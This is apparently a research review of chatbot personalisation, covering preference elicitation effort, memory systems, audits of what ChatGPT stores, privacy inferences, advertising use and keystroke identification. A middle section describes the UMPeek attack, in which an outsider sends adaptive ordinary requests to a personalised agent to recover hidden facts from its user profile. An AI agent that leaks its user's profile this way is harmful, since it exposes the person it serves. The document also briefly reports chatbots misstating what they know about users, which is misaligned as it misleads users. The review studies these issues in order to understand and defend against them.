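Participants engaged substantially more with the second version's suggestions. Yoshida and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that behaviour can help a system choose what to offer. However, engaging with a suggestion does not necessarily lead to a better story, and a study of ten people writing fiction provides little evidence of how a patient would respond to a chatbot that detected pauses in her typing.

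## The effort each method asks of users

ExPerT could stop asking people to rate their expertise only after they had labelled ten questions, so even an implicit method can begin with work for the user. More work may follow once the chatbot is in use:

| Part of the effort | Example | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Writing custom instructions | Seconds, words typed |
| Answering questions | Telling the chatbot whose scan it is | Number of questions, seconds, workload ratings |
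| Repeating oneself | Asking for plain language again in a new chat | Repeated requests, words typed |
| Noticing errors | Realising that an answer was meant for a nurse | Share of errors found, reading time |
| Correcting errors | "No, I meant my father's scan" | Correction turns, seconds |
| Checking what is stored | Reading through a list of memories | Seconds, share of users who find the list |

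Researchers can easily count the turns in a chat log, but a long conversation may be a productive one. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), 57.0% of users' messages extended or built on an earlier task, and only 2.9% tried the same task again or revised it. Length can also be a sign of trouble. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), conversations that users judged to have failed averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. According to the same paper, turn counts are ambiguous unless researchers also know whether the user thought the conversation had worked.

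A narrower measure, the coding scheme in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), counts only messages in which a student rephrases or corrects a request that ChatGPT has misread. These messages typically start with "I mean" or "no I meant". The measure misses users who put up with the wrong answer or leave.

### Answering questions or writing instructions

A user can describe their preferences in writing or answer questions about them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods in an early experiment with 388 people. Each person had up to five minutes to convey their views on one subject: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph. Others talked to GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions or made up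 examples for them to judge. In the article task, two further groups labelled existing articles.

Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. (The paper counts ten comparisons, although three kinds of question on three subjects make nine.) Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, but the experiment was too small to establish this for stealing bread.

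Participants also rated how mentally demanding the task was, from 1 to 7. Those who answered questions generally found the task no more demanding than those who wrote did, and often less demanding, especially with yes-or-no questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues plot these ratings without giving the numbers, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. The ratings also don't measure how long each method took. The questions continued until the five minutes were up, while writers could submit early.

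People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A user who has written custom instructions may similarly think they are complete, then have to correct the chatbot for weeks.

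Later studies also suggest that answering questions is not especially tiring. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared answering visual questions about a picture with writing a prompt for it. It used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. None of the six ratings differed significantly between the two methods, although the study could have missed a small difference.

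Questions can also change how much work users do after they get an answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half received an answer immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who were asked questions mostly disagreed that this took extra effort (2.8 on a seven-point scale). They wanted to send a follow-up request after 40% of the answers, compared with 54% for those who were not asked. They also spent less time reading each answer (55 seconds against 81) and evaluating it (60 seconds against 81).

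The two time savings add up to about 46 seconds per decision, but Zheng and colleagues did not count the time people spent answering the two questions. If answering took less than 46 seconds, the questions saved time overall.

Part of that saving came from less careful checking. Two of every three answers contained a deliberate error, such as a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the user needed it installed within one. People who had answered the chatbot's questions accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, and the others accepted 39%. The first group accepted 60% of the flawed answers when the error concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. The clearest real saving was in requests based on personal preference, which fell from 19% to 11% of answers because the chatbot already had those preferences.

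### Learning from ordinary use

An implicit method may save effort by learning from what users do anyway. Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004) tested this in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* with the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken dialogue system for finding restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. The system asked about features such as cuisine, price and parking to narrow down a list of about 1,900 restaurants.

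When a user accepted a suggestion, the system gave more weight to that restaurant, to the features the user had specified (such as price and cuisine) and to the values they had chosen (such as "cheap" and "Thai"). A rejection counted only against that restaurant, since a user who turned down one Thai restaurant might still like Thai food. The weights influenced what the system asked next and which restaurants it suggested.

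Thirteen people used this version for about 15 sessions each, and 11 used a version that did not learn.

| Average per conversation | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions, with learning | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Interactions, without learning | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Time, with learning | 181 s | 96 s |
| Time, without learning | 132 s | 152 s |

The trends differed significantly between the groups for both measures. The drop of 85 seconds may overstate the benefit, because the group with learning started slower. By the end, it was 56 seconds faster than the other group, whose conversations had become longer. Thompson, Göker and Langley suggest that people in the other group may have become less satisfied with the suggestions and explored more alternatives.

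The number of interactions also leaves out the times users had to repeat themselves. The speech recogniser rejected 28% of what they said, and the repetitions count only towards the time. The system's suggestions did not clearly improve as it learned. Users did not accept its first suggestion significantly more often than the comparison group did, and they were no more satisfied. The experiment is good evidence that learning from normal use can shorten a conversation, but the system still had to ask questions.

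The same researchers argue that learning about users unobtrusively takes less effort than questionnaires, which can irritate people before they have got anything useful. They also warn that users may not trust or understand a system whose behaviour changes from one conversation to the next. They suggest letting users view and edit what the system has learned, though this gives users another task.

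Inference can also reduce typing. Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues, in *Personalized Autocompletion of Interactions with LLM-based Chatbots*, tested a system that suggests how to finish a message. They measured the share of typing saved as

saved = (characters accepted − number of acceptances) / (characters in message − 1).

Accepting one suggestion of 21 characters in a message of 41 saves 20/40, or 50%, of the typing. With one suggestion shown at a time, the model Mistral-7B saved 26.75% without any history and 37.83% with the user's ten previous messages. On a second set of conversations, ten messages raised the saving only from 26.48% to 29.95%. Using facts that users had stated in a survey, such as their age and country, saved almost as much there, 29.06%. The test simulated users by accepting any suggestion that matched their real message, and it did not count the effort of reading suggestions.

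### Remembering how users want to be treated

Users also do extra work when a chatbot forgets how they want it to behave. Twelve heavy chatbot users described their frustrations for *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), and one wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted".

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory prevents this kind of repetition in personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as scheduling and sending messages. An agent may complete a task correctly and still annoy its user by asking for unnecessary confirmation or explaining too much.

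The test had four simulated users, based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* under different names. Each had 14 preferences on things like tone, length and when the agent should act without asking. Some preferences differed between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions spanning four simulated months, the users only reacted to what the agent did, for instance by objecting to a reminder, and never named the setting they wanted. A preference changed in five of the sessions, for example after something the agent did had an unwelcome result.

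Li, Chen and colleagues then put each agent in situations where it had to choose among the possible settings. They ran four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four memory systems. Three of the memory systems searched the history for passages relevant to the user's latest message. The fourth kept a written file and gave the model the whole file each time.

| What the agent had | Correct choices |
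|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Memory it searched (three systems) | 49.9–50.0% |
| A file it read in full | 59.2% |
| The user's preference, stated directly | 96% or more |

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time, so the searched memories saved these users almost no effort. With the file, the agents still chose wrongly about four times in ten.

The main problem with the searched memories was finding the preference, even when the system had stored it. The search returned a usable preference in only seven of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In one example, every system had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder. One search found the old reminder but not the objection, and the agent inferred that the user wanted frequent reminders.

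Agents that used the file often applied a preference from work to personal life, or the reverse. Where a preference differed between the two, they got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. They were better at following changes over time, getting the preference right both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory.

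Agents that were told a preference chose the right setting but did not always follow it. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies fully followed a setting that the agent had been told and had correctly selected. One agent, for example, chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section explaining its choice of day. Users who have configured a chatbot may therefore still have to repeat their instructions.

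Li, Chen and colleagues did not measure how much time their simulated users lost, and four television characters are a narrow sample of users. But the gap between 59% and 96% is large enough to suggest that one clear statement can replace many rounds of reacting to an agent's mistakes.

### Errors that users have to find

A user can correct a wrong inference only after noticing its effects or finding it in the profile. Neither is easy when the system saves information by itself. ChatGPT saved 96% of the 2,050 memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) without an explicit request, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports about 95% for 7,051 memory updates. Some users do not know there is anything to check. The next section covers a finding that 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know about its memory banks.

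Even careful users may not see everything a chatbot has stored about them. In one test in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), the memory lists of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika displayed between 25% and 40% of the personal attributes the researchers looked for, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none. The researchers found more by asking the chatbots about specific attributes. Asking takes longer than reading a list, and users have to guess what the system might have stored.

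Memory systems can also record things that the user never agreed to. If a chatbot offers to keep its explanations short and the nurse moves on without answering, the system may store short explanations as her preference. In tests of two agents, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged were recorded as confirmed facts. A nurse who finds such an entry has to work out whether she agreed to it and forgot, or never agreed.

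Correcting a profile takes more than the few seconds needed to delete an entry. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to imagine telling a chatbot something they did not want it to remember. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. Some took several steps because they did not trust any single one. One person deleted both the conversation and the related memories to "cover my bases", but remained unsure whether the system could still use the information.

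The same people tried a version in which they chose categories of information beforehand, and the system did not remember conversations about those categories. Participants liked setting it up once instead of cleaning up repeatedly. Their median rating of mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. They still had to choose the categories and decide when to make exceptions.

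Xu, Ding and colleagues also surveyed 146 people who had wanted a chatbot to forget something. Some had struggled to find the right conversation or the controls for deleting it. Others had done nothing because they did not know what would work, so a log of their corrections would have shown no effort.

### When setup pays for itself

Setup takes time once, while repairs add up. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one minute of setup prevents all later misunderstandings about a user's preferences. Without setup, the chatbot infers these preferences, and the user spends ten seconds correcting it in a fraction f of later conversations. After N conversations, the repairs have taken 10 × f × N seconds. They equal the minute of setup when

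N = 60 / (10 × f) = 6 / f.

| Conversations that need a repair | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| 2% | 300 conversations |
| 5% | 120 conversations |
| 10% | 60 conversations |
| 25% | 24 conversations |

Someone who uses a chatbot three times a day and corrects it in every tenth conversation would need 20 days to recover the minute that setup takes. Someone who uses it once a month and corrects it at the same rate would need five years.

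The figures in *ThoughtTrace* allow a rough estimate of the fraction of conversations that need a repair. First requests made up 25.2% of users' messages, and repeated attempts and revisions made up 2.9%. If each conversation has one first request and at most one repeated attempt or revision, about 11.5% of conversations (2.9/25.2) would need a repair, and the break-even point would be about 52 conversations. But many repeated attempts have nothing to do with the user's preferences, so the true fraction is probably lower and the break-even point later.

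Setup is also unlikely to prevent every repair. If it reduces the share of conversations that need one from 10% to 5%, it saves half as much time, and users need 120 conversations to recover the time they spent on it.

Time spent checking and calibrating an inferred profile also favours explicit setup. Suppose the user of the inferred profile spends 30 seconds checking it after every 20 conversations, and the user with explicit settings does not need to. Checking adds an average of 1.5 seconds per conversation to the 1 second for repairs, and the break-even point falls from 60 conversations to 24. Calibration could remove the advantage of inference altogether, since ten ratings at six seconds each take as long as explicit setup.

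The calculation has a more serious flaw, because it counts only the errors that users notice. If the chatbot misjudges a user in 10% of conversations but she notices only half of these mistakes, she corrects it in 5% of conversations. The break-even point moves from 60 to 120 conversations, and inference appears to take half as much effort even though the answers are no better.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues avoid this by combining effort and accuracy in one quantity to minimise:

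α × effort + β × mismatch,

where mismatch is the average difference between the system's predictions and the user's real choices. The weights α and β express how much a saved minute is worth compared with a better answer. A user with a question about dinner might give more weight to the minute, and a patient with a question about her heart scan might give more weight to the answer.

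## What stored profiles expose and what users accept

Li, Tamkin and colleagues' formula weighs effort against answer quality but leaves out privacy exposure. If a chatbot asks the patient whether the heart scan is her own and she says yes, she has knowingly revealed one fact and could have refused to answer. When the system instead infers from "I can't stop looking it up" that she is anxious, it has drawn a conclusion she never stated and cannot easily check.

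But a question can also expose more than an inference. Before explaining what 45% means, a chatbot might ask about her medication, her insurance and her family's history of heart disease, though it needs none of this for the explanation. It would learn much less about her if it inferred only that she wants plain language, used that guess for one reply and then discarded it.

Asking users questions does not prevent inference either, because their answers give the system more text to draw conclusions from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants help with an email requesting sick leave. A language model could make plausible guesses about her position at work, her relationship with her manager and her health problem, even though she has mentioned none of them.

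### An audit of ChatGPT's memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States. The users requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The files contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that produced these memories, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven.

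The finding that ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories without a request depends on a keyword search. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found them in 84 cases. The words they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But it would have to have missed more than 900 for users to have requested half of the memories.

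The researchers then had GPT-4o label what the memories contained:

| Content | Share of memories | Participants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

Two of the researchers checked the first two labels on 100 English memories. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. Labelling errors matter most for a rare category. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 3% of ordinary memories as specially protected, about two-fifths of the 7% it flagged would be mistakes.

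OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet in the audit, 35% of participants had at least one memory about health, the most common kind of specially protected data found. The audit is better evidence that such memories exist than of how common they are.

The figure for psychological content is less alarming than it sounds, because the category includes any preference, goal, belief, feeling or gap in knowledge. It covers a person's fear of failure, but also the fact that someone had not known what a Gantt chart was. Desires, which include ordinary preferences, appeared in 73% of the memories with psychological content, and memory is meant to record preferences. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all memories.

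ChatGPT mostly stored things that users had told it. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's current conversation or in memories from earlier ones. This is a crude measure, since a memory can reuse someone's words and still misrepresent them. GPT-4o also judged whether each memory followed from what the user had written:

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
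| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o rated this memory as weakly supported. Some memories may have received low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to.

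Even a few wrong memories can spoil many later answers, as in the example of the father's scan. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), Loomba and Leong point out that the law can regulate what a system infers about a user as strictly as the user's own words.

The audit's main lesson is that ChatGPT mostly kept information people had mentioned for one purpose for use in others, rather than discovering secrets. The percentages may not apply to ChatGPT's newer memory, which continually updates a broader summary, because the researchers counted entries in the earlier list of separate memories.

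They also tried to estimate what ChatGPT could have stored, by training open-weight models to imitate its memory and applying them to thousands of further messages. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. But they had already removed messages that had no personal content and had not led to a memory, so some of this increase comes from the selection.

The researchers' proposed protection, *Attribution Shield*, warns users what a system could infer from a message and suggests a less personal version. It might change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages with two models, one given further training and one given only examples. GPT-4o rated 94% of the further-trained model's versions and all of the other model's as less revealing than the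 originals. By the researchers' own ratings, the answers remained as useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

Those are good results for a small test, but the tool removes information that a chatbot could use to help. If it changed the patient's message to "What does an ejection fraction of 45% mean?", the message would no longer show the system that she is frightened, but the chatbot would also lack that information when choosing its tone. Repeated questions about one subject can also be revealing, even if each one is impersonal.

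### Inference as an attack

Anyone who obtains a person's writing can try to infer personal details from it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to work out facts such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the same work.

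A stored profile can expose facts about a user even though it leaves out most of the wording of the original conversations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that recovers such facts from the choices that a personalised agent makes. Exact wording is harder to recover from a summary. In a test that the paper cites, summarising key facts reduced the exact recovery of unusual strings planted in the text by 64 to 76%.

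The attacker is someone who deals with the user's agent, such as a colleague or a company, and can send it only ordinary requests. Suppose the attacker asks the agent to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet. The agent recommends vegetarian places, so the attacker guesses that the profile describes a vegetarian. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice, then asks it to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess, and a menu full of meat counts against it. If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would reveal nothing about the profile. The attacker accepts a guess only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

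Li, Xiao and colleagues tested the UMPeek attack on 16,323 benchmark interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. UMPeek achieved an F1 score of 0.619, where 1 is perfect, and the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. The agent's first answer alone revealed almost nothing. Choosing each request based on earlier replies mattered most. On a smaller set of tests, this approach scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed sequence of about the same number of requests.

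They also tried the attack on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0. They supplied invented conversation histories and chose 20 facts that each service had kept. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek averaged 0.500, while the best alternative averaged 0.180. With so few facts, its lead on Google's service could be due to chance. In one case, an agent with a hidden profile was asked for lesser-known places in Iceland. It suggested spots that suited photographers, which revealed the user's interest in travel photography.

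The attack depends on an agent that answers other people on the user's behalf. The patient's chatbot talks only to her, so strangers cannot attack it this way, but they might be able to attack an assistant that books her appointments. The researchers tested only facts that the services had definitely stored, so the scores do not measure how much of a real person's life an attacker could reconstruct.

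The leak is difficult to prevent because it comes from personalisation itself. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that defences applied to single responses left much of the information recoverable. Stronger controls, which took account of earlier requests, reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful to its owner. A preference that the user typed into a settings page can leak through the agent's choices just as an inferred one can.

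### Which inferences people accept

Experiments from before modern chatbots suggest that people react badly to personalisation when they did not know about the data collection behind it. *Unraveling the Personalization Paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015) found that greater personalisation made people more willing to click on online advertisements when the company had collected their information openly. It did not when the company had collected the information covertly, because people then felt vulnerable. Signs that the company was trustworthy could offset this effect.

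Sundar and Marathe (2010), in *Personalization versus Customization*, compared a news website that users tailored themselves with one that the system tailored for them. Experienced users rated the content more highly when they had tailored it themselves, while other users preferred the system to do it. In a second experiment, this pattern appeared when participants heard that the site might use their browsing information, and reversed when they heard that it would not. Users' preference for explicit or implicit personalisation may therefore depend on both their skill and what happens to their data.

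Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to inferences drawn from their own chats. Their tool extracted facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and used them to infer other details, such as personality traits, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences. The participants chose about half of them, and the rest were the ones the tool ranked as most sensitive among those not chosen.

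Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort with an inference was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but not surprising, and 4.82 for those that were neither. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the system to reach it from her conversations.

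A more accurate system would have removed only some of this discomfort. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate. In one case, the tool had treated a detail in a job advertisement as a fact about the person who pasted it in. But participants were also uncomfortable with 15 inferences they considered accurate, including one about unpublished research and one about legal records connected with gender identity. In 23 cases, they thought an inference was correct but not useful for the system to have. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work did not see why it should remember anything about their family.

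Participants also distinguished between what they had told ChatGPT about themselves and what they had pasted in for a task. They generally objected to ChatGPT drawing lasting conclusions from pasted material, which implicit personalisation often relies on.

Their comfort depended even more on who would use an inference, and for what:

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
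|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even the nine participants who were highly concerned about privacy in general were moderately comfortable with use by the AI company (3.56). Several people reasoned that they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return. The questions always paired a recipient with a purpose, so the study cannot show whether people objected to advertisers as the recipient or to advertising as the purpose.

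The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People who agree to let researchers' software analyse their chat history may also be less worried about inference than people who refuse. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may infer quite different things.

### Wanted and actual personalisation

*Personalization Double Binds*, a much larger study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, compares what people want from personalisation with what chatbots do. The researchers first asked 1,200 people in the United States whether they would want a personalised answer to various questions. Two-thirds wanted one when asking what to make for dinner, but only 21% did when asking about a piece of Python code. On average, people wanted personalised answers to 57% of travel questions and 41% of health questions.

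In April and May 2025, another 800 people, half using ChatGPT and half using Gemini, turned on personalisation in their own accounts and pasted in 13 standard questions. Seven of these asked for five recommendations, such as films or haircuts. Wang and colleagues counted a recommendation as personalised if it was not among the five most common answers. By this measure, both chatbots personalised most topics more than people wanted, but personalised cuisines and dating apps less than people wanted. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four.

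This measure cannot distinguish personalisation from chance. A chatbot that picked five films at random from a list of 50 would score almost 90%. The evidence that chatbots personalise more than people want is therefore weak. The result for cuisines is stronger, because a chatbot that gives almost everyone the same answer is clearly not adapting to their tastes.

Comparisons between groups are a better test, since random variation should affect all groups equally. Most differences by race and gender were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also differed in the credit cards and neighbourhoods it suggested. When the researchers stated a user's race or gender in the prompt, the differences became extreme. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every user whom the prompt described as Black, whereas only one of 400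 ChatGPT users in the field study received that suggestion. Tests that state a user's identity in the prompt can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the profile a chatbot builds up in ordinary use.

More personalisation would not please everyone. Black respondents worried more than White respondents that answers would be too generic (6.2 against 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and that they would be stereotyped (6.4 against 3.6). Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because turning personalisation off makes generic answers more likely and turning it on makes stereotyping more likely.

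Many people had not made that choice knowingly. Wang and colleagues found that 68% of the ChatGPT users they asked had not known about its memory banks, the lists of stored facts that users could inspect and edit. That included 55% of the users whose lists already contained something. The lists that people agreed to share included health histories, illegal drug use, details about friends and children and, in one case, "Plans to investigate Claude as an alternative AI."

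After looking at their lists, 23% of participants wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% thought they might. Even so, 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing the personalised answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. However, the researchers had told everyone to turn it on for the study, so some people may have wanted their old settings back.

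What people say about privacy also differs from what they do. For an earlier version of the paper, *Personalization in Practice*, the researchers offered a random half of the participants an extra $0.40 to upload their memory lists, and this half was twice as likely to do so. But the lists were going to university researchers, and Monteiro and colleagues found that the recipient matters a great deal, so the result does not show that participants would sell the same list to an advertiser for $0.40.

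Users cannot rely on asking a chatbot what it has learned about them. Wang and colleagues had participants ask whether the chatbot knew their name. It told 39% of those who had entered a name in ChatGPT's settings that it did not know. Of those who had not supplied a name, 24% were still given one, and it was wrong in 15 of these 36 cases.

### What current products keep, use and delete

ChatGPT now gives users many controls, but each covers only part of what the system holds. OpenAI describes their effects as follows, except for the last row, which comes from OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*:

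| What the user does | What this stops or removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | Its use in future answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Details remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Turns off memory | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns it on again |
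| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | Future access to the app | Past chats that used its content |
| Deletes advertising data | Its use in choosing ads, and the data within 30 days | The chats |

To remove one fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other chat, file or connected app that contains it. A temporary chat avoids some of this work, and the user can decide at the start whether it may use existing memories. OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is turned off.

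OpenAI applies stricter defaults in some workplaces. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off unless an administrator makes it available, and OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information when they use it. ChatGPT may therefore remember the nurse's preferences at home but not at the hospital.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, and they may now appear for users of its Free and Go plans in some other countries. If a user has turned on personalised ads, the system can choose them using past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. If not, it still uses the current conversation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI picks ads from the current topic and not from past chats or memories, but this matches only the setting with personalised ads turned off.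 Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

According to OpenAI, advertisers never receive chats, memories or names, only totals such as views and clicks. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were uncomfortable with a different arrangement, in which advertisers would use the inferences themselves. Some people may accept OpenAI's arrangement more readily, but it still uses their profile for something other than answering their questions. OpenAI also doesn't show ads in conversations about health. It is unclear from its help page whether the patient's questions about her scan could affect which ads she sees later, in a chat about something else.

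According to the same page, OpenAI already estimates users' ages, partly from their behaviour, to avoid showing ads to people under 18. The signals include the age they gave, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how their use changes and the topics they discuss. Users who gave their true age have no obvious way of knowing what the system concluded from the other signals.

Meta uses conversations with its assistant for advertising more directly. Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) dates this practice from 16 December 2025. Proton sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the subject. However, 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that a working group of Japan's communications ministry also found that Meta uses adults' exchanges with Meta AI for ads.

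Data also flows the other way, from advertising to the chatbot. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta planned to personalise its AI's answers with data that other businesses share about their customers, starting in July 2026 in the United States and several other countries. A user might then get answers based on a purchase she never mentioned to the chatbot. She can turn this personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data. According to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), the company has since changed how it presents itself and is making privacy protections a centrepiece of new products, including its assistant Muse.

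Wang and colleagues describe Gemini as also using information from outside the chat, namely a person's Google search history, which may contain questions they would never put to a chatbot. Monteiro and colleagues note that Claude and ChatGPT let users read and delete the memories stored about them, but argue that such controls are not enough for inferences. A user who finds "socially isolated" in a profile may want to do more than delete it, such as see which messages led to it, correct it, or let only the chatbot use it.

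## What typing records expose and how the law treats inferences

A user who finds "socially isolated" in a chatbot's list of memories about her can object. She could learn little from a log of her key presses, but software could use it to recognise her under another name or to look for signs of illness.

### How typing identifies a person

A recognition system starts with a template, a summary of how someone usually types. The template might hold the mean and standard deviation of the time between each common pair of keys. When a new sample arrives, the system measures how far its timings are from the template. Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics*, give one standard formula:

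D = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ.

Here, x is a new timing, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the same keys in the template, and N is the number of timings compared. Suppose the nurse's template has means of 110, 95 and 120 milliseconds for three key pairs, with standard deviations of 20, 15 and 30. A new sample of 130, 80 and 180 milliseconds is 1, 1 and 2 standard deviations away, so D is about 1.33. A sample of 170, 140 and 120 milliseconds gives a D of 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the system accepts the first sample as hers and rejects the second.

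A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the right person more often. The *equal error rate* is the rate of each mistake at the threshold where both rates are the same. At an equal error rate of 5%, the system accepts 5% of strangers' samples and rejects 5% of the right person's, compared with 50% of each if it guessed.

Recognising people by their typing is harder with ordinary writing than with a password, because every message contains different key pairs. Ayotte and colleagues used everyday typing that a background program had recorded from 103 people. Earlier methods needed several examples of the same key pair in the new sample, but theirs compared each timing separately with the person's stored template. Its equal error rate was 9.7% with 100 key pairs, about one long sentence, and 7.8% with 200, compared with previous bests of 35.3% and 15.3%.

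Systems have improved a good deal since 2020. TypeNet, a neural network from 2021, converts each typing sample into a list of numbers, so that samples from the same person end up close together. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares TypeNet with its successors on public data from more than 185,000 people. TypeNet's equal error rate is 6.76% on computers and 13.95% on phones. The best successor, Type2Branch (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024), achieves 3.33% and 3.61%. It needs only five samples of about 50 characters from each person, which a chatbot user might type in a few minutes.

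With a separate threshold for each person, Type2Branch's average error falls to 0.77% on computers and 1.03% on phones. These figures are optimistic, because the benchmark chooses each threshold using the same comparisons on which it scores the system. With one threshold for everybody, the results depend heavily on how strict it is:

| Strangers' samples accepted | Right person rejected, on computers | Right person rejected, on phones |
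|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.1% | 44.2% | 63.6% |

Suppose a provider searched 100,000 accounts for the author of an anonymous message typed on a computer. At the strictest of these thresholds, about 100 wrong accounts would match, and the system would miss the right one 44% of the time. Typing alone would rarely identify the author, but the provider could narrow the matches by location, language or subject. In this way, it could link a nurse's main account to a second one she keeps for questions about her own health.

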